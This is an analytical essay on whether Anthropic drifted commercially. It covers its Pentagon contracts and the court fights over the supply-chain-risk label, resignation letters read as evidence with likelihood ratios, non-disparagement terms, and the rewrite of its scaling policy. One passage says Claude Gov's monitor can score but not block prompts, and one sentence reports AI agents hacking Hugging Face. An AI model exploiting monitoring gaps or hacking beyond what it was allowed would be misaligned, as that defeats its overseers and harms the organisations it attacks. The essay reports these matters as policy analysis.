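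By January 2026 the rules for military customers were looser. They permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's later lawsuit against the government. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as they always had.

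This loosening is probably the best evidence of compromise in Anthropic's military work. The company had announced a limit on cyber operations and then allowed at least some of them for a customer with an enormous budget. Most people who read the 2024 announcement would not have expected the company to permit hacking by the Pentagon eighteen months later. Anthropic could reply, perhaps correctly, that it never meant "malicious" to cover authorized military operations.

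Anthropic also had much less oversight of these customers than of others. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores or read the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. It therefore had to trust the Pentagon to keep to the contract, and might never have learned of a violation.

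The obvious reason for this arrangement is secrecy, because no intelligence agency would let a supplier read its classified work. But Anthropic chose to supply Claude on those terms when it could have declined.

### The October 2025 statement

The praise for Trump comes mainly from a statement on American AI leadership that Amodei published on 21 October 2025. A week earlier, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means scaring politicians into writing rules that a large company can meet but its smaller rivals can't. Sacks was responding to an essay about the dangers of AI by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders.

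Amodei replied that Anthropic and the administration wanted the same thing, for AI to benefit Americans and for the United States to keep its lead. He strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance's recent comments on AI. He noted that Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and supported the president's efforts to expand the energy supply, and he cited the $200 million Pentagon agreement as an example of working together. He also denied that Claude was unusually biased politically.

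Critics saw this as appeasement, and the timing partly supports them. Anthropic's chief executive stressed his agreement with the administration days after one of its officials attacked him. The company was also starting to discuss a new military deployment with the Pentagon that autumn, so it had a commercial reason to be friendly.

People who saw Amodei's praise as ordinary diplomacy could point out that it was for particular policies, some of which Anthropic plainly wanted anyway. An AI company needs a lot of electricity, whoever is president. Any firm that hopes to influence regulation also has to get along with the government.

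The diplomatic reading seems closer to the truth, because Amodei gave up nothing of substance. In the same statement, he defended two of the positions that had annoyed Sacks: Anthropic's opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and its support for SB 53, a California law that makes large AI developers publish their safety plans. Dropping either position to win a contract would have been commercial drift.

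But the statement may not have been entirely candid. In a memo to staff on 27 February 2026, which The Information published, Amodei was far less generous about the administration. According to Judge Rita Lin's summary, he concluded that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for holding to its limits. Relations had collapsed by then, so he may have changed his mind. Either way, the friendly words in October had gained Anthropic little. On the day of the memo, Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY".

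Anthropic returned to a softer tone within a week. In *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026), Techdirt said the company's new public statement sounded intimidated. Anthropic sued the government three days after the article appeared.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

The talks in autumn 2025 were about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause that let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI services contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

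Amodei gave different reasons for the two bans. He argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines choose and attack targets without a person deciding, and that a mistake could be terrible. This was a judgment about today's models, so Anthropic could in principle change its position as they improve.

He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that the law was not written to address. An agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records about ordinary people. Its staff could never read them all, but a model could combine them into a profile of each person. There may be no law against this, because until recently no one could do it. A promise to keep to "lawful uses" would therefore offer little protection.

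Neither argument was an objection to war. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations". When Pentagon officials complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during one operation, he told them the company had no objection to it.

The two limits may not have been absolute either. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception. Michael described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought control over operations beyond its usage rules. Still, a commander would have good reason to dislike a contract that involved asking Anthropic for an exception during an attack.

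Sharma left during these negotiations. His line about "pressures to set aside what matters most" fits them fairly well, since Anthropic said that removing the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". But his letter doesn't mention the military, and the company had not conceded either limit when he posted it. If the negotiations were one of the pressures he meant, that pressure came from a government as well as from a market.

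### Demands and penalties

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

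The two threats were inconsistent, as Lin later pointed out, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth went further and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". This ban would have covered a defence contractor that used Claude only to write advertisements. The formal designation came on 3 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its departments 180 days to remove the company's products.

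Congress created the supply chain power in 2010 to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems or spy through them. In a four-page memo dated 2 March, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But on 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

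Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. It has won one case and lost the other.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Law that Hegseth used | Military procurement law of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Penalties suspended, 26 March | Request to suspend the penalty refused, 8 April |
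| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | Against Anthropic by 2–1, 25 September |

In California, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The military had worked with Anthropic's restrictions for about two years and had given the company a Top Secret clearance in that time. No one there had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the argument became public. Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic had acted "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

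Lin also ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before being punished, and that Hegseth had no power to make contractors boycott the company. She rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so it would not have to buy Claude again even if Anthropic won completely.

The judges in Washington were more willing to defer to the military. In April they described the threat to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and weighed it against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints their order, in which they attribute the designation to Anthropic's refusal rather than to its public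 criticism.

At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, formed the majority in September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their opinion as finding "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented.

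Their reasoning about unpredictability would apply to every company's models, so it doesn't explain why only Anthropic's should be removed. The Pentagon's loss of trust set Anthropic apart, and the courts disagreed about whether that was a legitimate reason or a cover for retaliation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes the narrower criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

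On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that they would probably agree. He noted that the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

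For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's ruling against the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors still stands. The government had appealed her first order, from March, but both sides asked for that appeal to wait until the Washington court had ruled.

Meanwhile, parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities, and Amodei discussed collaboration at the White House. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency began using the model around then, even though the agency is part of the Pentagon.

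### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told the California court that the full penalties would eliminate 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would have been a seventh of its run-rate revenue in February. A large estimate helped Anthropic's case, but Lin noted that the government had not rebutted it.

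The company has lost much less than that so far, mainly because Lin suspended the penalties within a month. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, though government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended. They also pointed out that its valuation had risen.

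But what Amodei could expect when he refused matters more here than the outcome. Hegseth had told him two days earlier what the penalties would be, and no court had yet stepped in. Amodei might have thought Hegseth was bluffing, but it would have been rash to count on that. Agreeing would have cost Anthropic almost nothing commercially. The company would have kept the contract and the goodwill of its largest potential customer, and hardly anyone outside the Pentagon could have seen how the military used Claude afterwards.

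Refusing had some business advantages too. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, which suggests its position was popular with the people it competes to hire. Trade associations, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians also supported it in Washington. A bank may trust a supplier more after watching it stand up to the Pentagon. But these benefits were uncertain, and the threatened loss was immediate. A company that cared only about profit would very probably have signed.

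The refusal is therefore strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic abandons any principle that gets expensive. It is weaker evidence about the company's safety work in general, because it concerns two limits that Anthropic had publicly tied to its identity. Giving them up would have been humiliating, while an executive can shorten a safety test with much less public attention.

It is unclear how much the refusal protected, because Anthropic couldn't enforce the two limits or check whether the Pentagon obeyed them. A written ban still has some value, since officials usually hesitate to break a contract and a whistleblower could cite it. But it protects much less than the safeguards Anthropic applies to its ordinary customers.

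### Is there a reason for defence work besides money?

Anthropic's defenders can reply that the military contracts follow from the company's stated views on democracies and need no commercial explanation. In an October 2024 essay, published a month before the Palantir announcement, Amodei argued that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain a military advantage over authoritarian rivals. In his January 2026 essay he added a limit, calling for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies".

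Together these views predict most of what Anthropic did. A company that believes democracies need AI to defend themselves should help them do so. If it also believes a democratic government could use AI to watch all its citizens, it should refuse to help with that. A desire for revenue predicts the contracts equally well, but not the refusal. The contracts by themselves are therefore poor evidence of drift, because Anthropic would probably have wanted this work even if it had paid badly. After it announced Mythos, for example, it committed "substantial resources, at no cost to national security customers", to securing critical software.

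The defence has weak points. Amodei's views about democracies fit badly with his decision to seek Gulf investors, and they don't show that money was unimportant. Anthropic's estimate of its possible losses implies that far more than the $200 million agreement depended on good relations with the Pentagon, since contractors that build Claude into their products can be worth more to Anthropic than the department itself. A belief in arming democracies also gives a company few reasons to turn down a democratic government's money. Between June 2024 and January 2026, Anthropic's rules for the military mostly changed as the Pentagon wanted, which either conviction or revenue would explain.

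Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) raises a different objection, from the government's side. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that it can't reasonably become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", because elected leaders answer to the public for how the country fights and "profit-seeking corporations" do not. On this view, someone who trusts democracies enough to arm them should also trust them to decide how to use the weapons.

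Thayer has a point about accountability, but it is not a strong one, because Anthropic did not try to pull Claude out of an operation or keep the Pentagon from buying elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth said at their meeting that he had many to choose from.

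## How much can one resignation show about a company?

Anthropic's investors and military contracts would be just as troubling, or just as harmless, if Sharma had stayed. For his departure to be evidence of commercial drift in its own right, it has to tell outsiders something they didn't already know. Writers who think it does rarely spell out their reasoning, but it seems to need four premises:

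1. A well-placed insider left Anthropic.
2. The insider wrote that people there face pressure to set aside their values.
3. The pressure came from the need for revenue and investment.
4. Anthropic gave in, and did things its safety mission would otherwise have ruled out.

The argument is right that Sharma resigned, that he wrote about pressure, and that he was well placed to observe his colleagues. He was less well placed to know why executives chose a launch date or an investor.

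Sharma never said that the pressure was commercial or that Anthropic gave in to it. Amodei's remarks that week make commercial pressure only a reasonable guess. Showing that Anthropic gave in requires other evidence, such as Amodei's memo about Gulf investors, and Sharma's letter adds very little to that evidence.

Sharma's sentence describes commercial drift only if he meant commercial pressure and Anthropic gave in to it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70% chance he meant commercial pressure and, if he did, a 50% chance that Anthropic gave in. The chance that both are true is then 35%. Anthropic might still have drifted in ways he never saw, but his letter wouldn't be a reason to believe it.

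### Other reasons to leave

Agarwal (2026), in *Anthropic AI engineer quits to pursue career in poetry*, wrote that Sharma had resigned "to pursue his passion for poetry". This is too simple, since a poetry degree was one hope among several, but Sharma's own words support it better than they support the commercial reading. He wanted work that would use "more of my particularities" and time to "set aside the structures that have held me", which someone could want even at a well-run company.

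Sharma's worry about crises beyond AI could also have led him to resign, since an AI company offers limited scope to work on them, however well it behaves. Another possible reason is that he had finished what he came to do.

The order of the letter gives these explanations some support. In Sharma's copy, he mentions the pressures only after his achievements and the world's crises. They are among his reasons for leaving, but he doesn't present them as the main one.

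None of this explains why Sharma mentioned the pressures. If he had been leaving only to write poetry, he could have left that sentence out, and he would have been unlikely to add a footnote about two confidential documents. The letter is therefore some evidence that something at Anthropic troubled him.

### Putting numbers on a vague letter

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence as the probability of seeing it if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

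Suppose someone thinks Anthropic is as likely to have drifted as not, and that a departing safety researcher would write a vague letter about pressures 30% of the time if the company had drifted and 20% of the time if it hadn't. These numbers are invented for illustration. Such a letter is 1.5 times as likely if Anthropic has drifted, so the odds of drift rise from even to 1.5 to 1, and the person's belief in drift rises from 50% to 60%.

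Suppose instead that the researcher's letter names specific decisions, such as a safety test that managers cut short to meet a launch date, and that the probability of such a letter is 0.1 if the company has drifted and 0.01 if it hasn't. The letter is then 10 times as likely if the company has drifted, so a reader who began with a 50% belief in drift should raise it to 91%.

A letter that names decisions is less likely than a vague one even at a company that has drifted, because caution and confidentiality discourage it. It is much stronger evidence anyway, since an honest researcher at a company that hadn't drifted would have almost nothing to put in it. Where a reader ends up also depends on where they started:

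| Belief in drift beforehand | After a vague letter | After a letter naming decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 71% |
| 50% | 60% | 91% |
| 80% | 86% | 98% |

On these numbers, a vague letter changes few minds. People who already distrusted Anthropic still distrust it, and slightly more than before.

A critic could reasonably say that 0.2 is too high. If vague letters had a probability of 0.4 under drift and 0.1 without it, belief would go from 50% to 80%. But Sharma's letter would be as damning as a list of bad decisions only if such letters were ten times as likely from a company that had drifted, which seems implausible. Anthropic hires idealists, who will notice lapses even at a decent company, and Sharma found the same failing in himself. South First warned early on that people tend to jump from "signal" to "scandal", which here roughly means treating a letter that is 1.5 times as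 likely under drift as if it were ten times as likely.

### Counting the same facts twice

The Decoder put Sharma's exit at the end of a list that included money from authoritarian states and defence work. Both were already public, since the Palantir partnership dated from 2024 and the Pentagon agreement and the Gulf memo from July 2025. A reader who thought these facts showed drift should have become more suspicious then, and should not count them again in February 2026.

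This mistake can have a large effect. Suppose, again for illustration, that the public facts together have a likelihood ratio of 2 and Sharma's letter has a ratio of 1.5. The public facts move a reader from 50% to 67%, and the letter then moves the reader to 75%. If the reader decides that the letter must be about the defence contracts and counts the contracts a second time, the reader reaches 86% without having learned anything new about them.

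This error is more likely with a vague letter than a specific one. Sharma wrote of "pressures" without saying what they were, so readers supplied examples they already knew, which the letter then seemed to confirm. If he was only reacting to news everyone had read, readers can learn something about him from his reaction but very little about Anthropic. His letter adds to the public facts only if it reflects things he saw inside the company. The footnote suggests that it does, but doesn't specify what he saw.

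### Loud exits and quiet ones

The public hears about resignations because they are striking. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?*, compared the reach of several. Jan Leike's 2024 post on leaving OpenAI drew 6.1 million views. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained models at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a post that passed 100 million views within days.

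Lichtenberg cautions against treating a warning's reach as a sign of its credibility. He cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process by which a belief comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning or a false one. Coxon also posted when many Americans had already turned against data centres, which gave him a more receptive audience than Sharma had.

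Most people who leave a company write nothing newsworthy, and their exits are evidence too. Hawley mentioned the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro, who went to OpenAI early in 2026, apparently without a public complaint. In the invented example, a researcher leaving a company that has drifted complains vaguely with probability 0.3 and specifically with probability 0.1, so the probability of no complaint is 0.6, compared with 0.79 at a company that hasn't drifted. A quiet exit should therefore lower belief in drift from 50% to about 43%. If Sharma's letter had raised it to 60%, one quiet exit by a comparable colleague would lower it to 53%.

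People who count critical resignation letters but ignore the employees who never write one will come to believe almost any charge against a large enough company, because someone will eventually leave it unhappy.

The evidence should include safety-minded people who join Anthropic as well as those who leave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move to help design Claude's character, after more than six years at a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The Gulf memo and the Pentagon agreement were already public, and they didn't deter Carlsmith. But new hires know less about a company than people who have worked there, and Carlsmith showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. Anthropic also benefits from publicizing its recruits. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them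 down*, reported that Amodei wants new hires to explain their choice to the companies they rejected.

Worried employees can also speak out without resigning. In July 2026, according to Lichtenberg, more than 1,100 people at the leading AI companies, including some of Anthropic's founders, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

### What leavers are free to say

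A departing employee's silence is evidence against drift only if the employee was free to complain. If a contract stopped everyone from complaining, a quiet exit would be equally likely whether or not the company had drifted.

Money is the gentler restraint on what former employees say. Employees of AI companies receive much of their pay in shares, so a former employee who damages the company's reputation may lose a good deal of money. Fore reports that Anthropic's listing made hundreds of people millionaires, and anyone who held shares in February 2026 could hope for the same. Sharma had worked there long enough to own some, but he hasn't said whether he did, so it would be unfair to attribute his vagueness to money.

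Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, or become his to keep. Giving up that money is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's main rival.

A non-disparagement agreement forbids someone to criticize a company, and some also forbid them to reveal that they signed it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* describes how OpenAI silenced hundreds of former employees this way without many current staff knowing. After a journalist exposed the practice in 2024, OpenAI released some of them from their agreements. The post invited former staff who were free to criticize OpenAI to say so publicly, so that readers could notice who had stayed silent.

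In mid-2024 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that the company had also put non-disparagement terms by default into severance agreements and into some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested shares and had been removing them since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission. He added that it would not enforce old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

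McCandlish at first described some agreements as "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Commenters objected that the agreements they had seen clearly forbade it. He replied that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement, and that everyone was now free to say they had signed one. A researcher who left in 2022 after six months confirmed signing one in return for a cash payment. When asked, Anthropic released that researcher from both the ban on criticism and the requirement to keep the agreement secret.

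Once freed from the contract, the researcher mainly criticized Anthropic for seeming too willing to push the frontier of AI and make the race worse, and for not explaining its position clearly. In at least this case, the contract had not been hiding a scandal.

Disputes over such terms continue elsewhere. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth About AI*, reported in November that Google DeepMind employees in London were growing frustrated with legal limits on what they could say. The contracts restrict criticism for life. Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed its contracts for new employees (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind*, 2026).

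Sharma resigned well after Anthropic changed its policy, and he mentions only "internal confidentiality agreements". These protect information, such as the two documents in his footnote, and don't normally stop someone from expressing an opinion. They explain why he didn't publish the documents, but not why he never wrote that the pressure was about money, a statement that would have revealed no secret. Others who left Anthropic later in the year were far blunter, so his vagueness was probably at least partly a choice.

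Confidentiality can also distort what people do share. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes working there between October 2022 and May 2023. He says he favoured emotionally intense moments, partly because sharing them would not violate the spirit of the agreements he had signed. As a result, readers learn less about how the company made decisions than about its food, including the croissants, a visiting sushi chef and a founder's view that rice and beans would set a better tone.

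### What other leavers blamed

Several people have explained their departures more fully than Sharma did. Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and Zoë Hitzig left it in February 2026. Benton and Zarkesh left Anthropic around the end of August 2026, and Coxon left in early September. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) appeared a few days after Coxon left. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) appeared in late November and was updated on 1 December.

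| Who left | Employer | What they blame | Role of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | OpenAI | Products taking priority over safety | Strongly implied |
| Hitzig | OpenAI | Plans for advertising in ChatGPT | Central |
| Sharma | Anthropic | Unexplained pressures | Not stated |
| Coxon | Anthropic | A race to build superintelligence first | Secondary to fear of rivals |
| Benton | Anthropic | Competition that makes every company neglect safety | Part of the competition |
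| Zarkesh | Anthropic | The belief that Anthropic has to stay ahead | Secondary to conviction |

The resignation letters that come closest to alleging commercial drift are about OpenAI. Hitzig's is the clearest, because she objected to a particular way of making money. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that an OpenAI researcher, presumably Hitzig, had left over "ethical concerns". That came one line after it mentioned an Anthropic researcher who was leaving partly to write, which could cause the same confusion as ABC15's report.

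Coxon faulted both of his employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, for different reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

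His post criticized how the whole industry works, and he said he was leaving it altogether. He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also didn't think private companies should decide on their own to build such systems.

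Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" eventually. His account counts a good deal against the premise that Anthropic gave in, since he is the most famous critic to leave the company and had no Anthropic shares to protect. But four months is a short time, and someone who trained models might never have heard about an argument over a safety test.

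Benton argued that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much, and wrote that this was "not about one particular company". He thought Anthropic was partly lucky not to have had an incident as serious as OpenAI's, in which hundreds of AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. He proposed more public disclosure, stricter reporting of accidents and outside checks, and was joining METR to work on those checks. He also noted that companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might currently break antitrust law, an obstacle that no single company could remove by caring less about revenue.

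These witnesses are not fully independent. Benton wrote that Coxon's resignation had made him want to say more, and Zarkesh wrote that "recent events" made speaking feel necessary. Three critical letters in three months are stronger evidence than one, but weaker than three independent letters would be.

### Agreement from inside

Staff who stayed at Anthropic agreed with Coxon to an unusual extent. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied that Coxon was "correct" that people there believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within a decade. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Benton, who had worked under Hubinger, vouched for his sincerity and pointed out that he had worked on the problem since long before there was money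 in language models.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, blamed commercial pressure and fear of rivals for the industry's persistence. In the same thread, he wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. He also wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Hubinger confirmed the danger, which neither Coxon nor the company disputed. Hubinger's comment about Anthropic's best efforts is evidence against the charge of drift. Marks is more useful to the critics because he is a current manager and names money as one of two causes, but he didn't say which of Anthropic's decisions money had changed.

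Amodei's reply was less direct. So8res (2026) complains in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to insisting that Coxon had not mainly been criticizing Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this claim almost immediately. Amodei was partly right, since the post was about an industry and Coxon had not accused Anthropic of a specific lapse, but the phrase "neither company" includes Anthropic.

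### Racing out of conviction

Zarkesh proposes a different explanation, which could hold even if no one at Anthropic cared about money. Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024 and later led a team that built internal research infrastructure. Zarkesh still thinks that Anthropic's founding premise was sincere and that Amodei cares immensely about the world.

In this account, the trouble begins with the belief that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good with powerful AI. People who believe this can conclude that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead, and that any precaution that slows the company down carries its own safety risk, because someone less careful could overtake it. They can then compromise on safety while believing that doing so makes the world safer. Zarkesh grew disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might leave Anthropic behind.

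People who hold this belief also have reasons not to question it. If OpenAI's leaders turned out to be equally worried about AI, Anthropic would lose much of its justification for racing them, so its staff have a motive to think badly of OpenAI. Zarkesh adds that people who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. Coxon noticed something similar in his few months at Anthropic, and told Mills of "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

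Zarkesh sees the results in Anthropic's changing strategy. At first the company was unsure whether it should work on making AI more capable. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually it came to see progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. Zarkesh also says that Anthropic gave up two safety policies because of competitive pressure. One was a promise to pause on its own under certain conditions. The other was a plan to stop offering "zero data retention", under which Anthropic keeps no record of what a business customer sends, presumably making misuse harder to detect.

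This differs from commercial drift because, in Zarkesh's account, the choices follow from the mission, or one interpretation of it, instead of going against it. Replacing every investor with a charity would not change much, because the staff would still think they had to win.

The two accounts are hard to separate because staying ahead is so expensive. Vendrov remembers that in late 2022, months before Sharma arrived, the company was pursuing "boring use cases like automating customer support" to earn revenue, so that it could raise more money, train bigger models and do more research. If his memory is accurate, it weakens the claim that Anthropic became commercial only later.

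Cases where Anthropic had to choose between revenue and its lead are more informative. When it withheld its Mythos model from general sale, it gave up revenue but could presumably keep using the model for its own research. That fits a company that cares more about its lead than its income. However, Zarkesh reports that Anthropic has recently delayed its next big training run and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and gives the company a great deal of credit for both decisions. They put its lead at risk, so the belief in staying ahead evidently doesn't determine everything the company does.

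An agreement among the leading laboratories to slow down together would be a harder test. Zarkesh praises OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, as a first step towards a shared limit. He concedes that OpenAI may favour this measure because it suits the company. Any workable limit will help some companies more than others. Zarkesh fears that Anthropic will find good arguments against every proposed limit, and may not be able to tell whether it is defending safety or its own position.

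Zarkesh's account has weaknesses as well. Much of it took shape after the resignation, during hundreds of conversations with people at other laboratories, AI safety researchers and journalists, so it is partly an outsider's view. Money may also matter more than Zarkesh allows, because people have little reason to examine a belief closely when it makes them rich and lets them think they are doing good.

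But it fits Sharma's sentence about setting aside "what matters most" at least as well as the commercial reading does. In a company like the one Zarkesh describes, the pressure would come mainly from well-meaning colleagues with persuasive reasons to keep going. Vendrov remembers feeling in December 2022 that Anthropic was not "doing what matters", but staying because he couldn't win any of the arguments.

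## Did Anthropic weaken its safety commitments, and was money the reason?

On 24 February 2026, fifteen days after Sharma's last day, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop developing models that it couldn't make acceptably safe. Anyone can compare the old rules with the new ones, so this change is a more direct test of commercial drift than Sharma's letter. The commitment became weaker, but it is much less certain that money was the reason. Anthropic blamed its competitors and its own inconclusive tests, and both explanations have some merit.

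### What Anthropic had promised

In the first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to have matching safeguards ready if a model reached a certain level of ability. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy. The last version before the rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), kept the core of this promise, which Anthropic described as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

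Anthropic had already loosened some of the rules around that promise. In October 2024 it began allowing six months of improvements to a model, instead of three, before a full round of tests, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define tests for the next safety level by the time it reached the current one. Garrison Lovely accused Anthropic of breaking this commitment with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic was following its current rules when it released that model, but it had changed them less than two months earlier.

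The change of 14 May 2025 looks worse. The level 3 security standard had always excluded one kind of attacker, a highly sophisticated insider working for a foreign state, and Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Opus 4, the first model to need level 3 safeguards. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger from biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting past its filters. That may be right, but the company narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it. Of all the policy changes, this one fits a commercial motive best, though Anthropic might have met the old standard anyway.

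### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February, separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Situation | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for a dangerous model aren't ready | No training or deployment | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
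| A model could help expert teams make new biological weapons | Safeguards above level 3 | Protections at least as strong as level 3, covering more uses |
| Plans for future safeguards | Requirements | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that the catastrophic risks were contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

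Several companies are now close together, and Anthropic thinks some of them are less careful than it is. This situation is neither of the two above, and Anthropic has not promised to delay anything in it.

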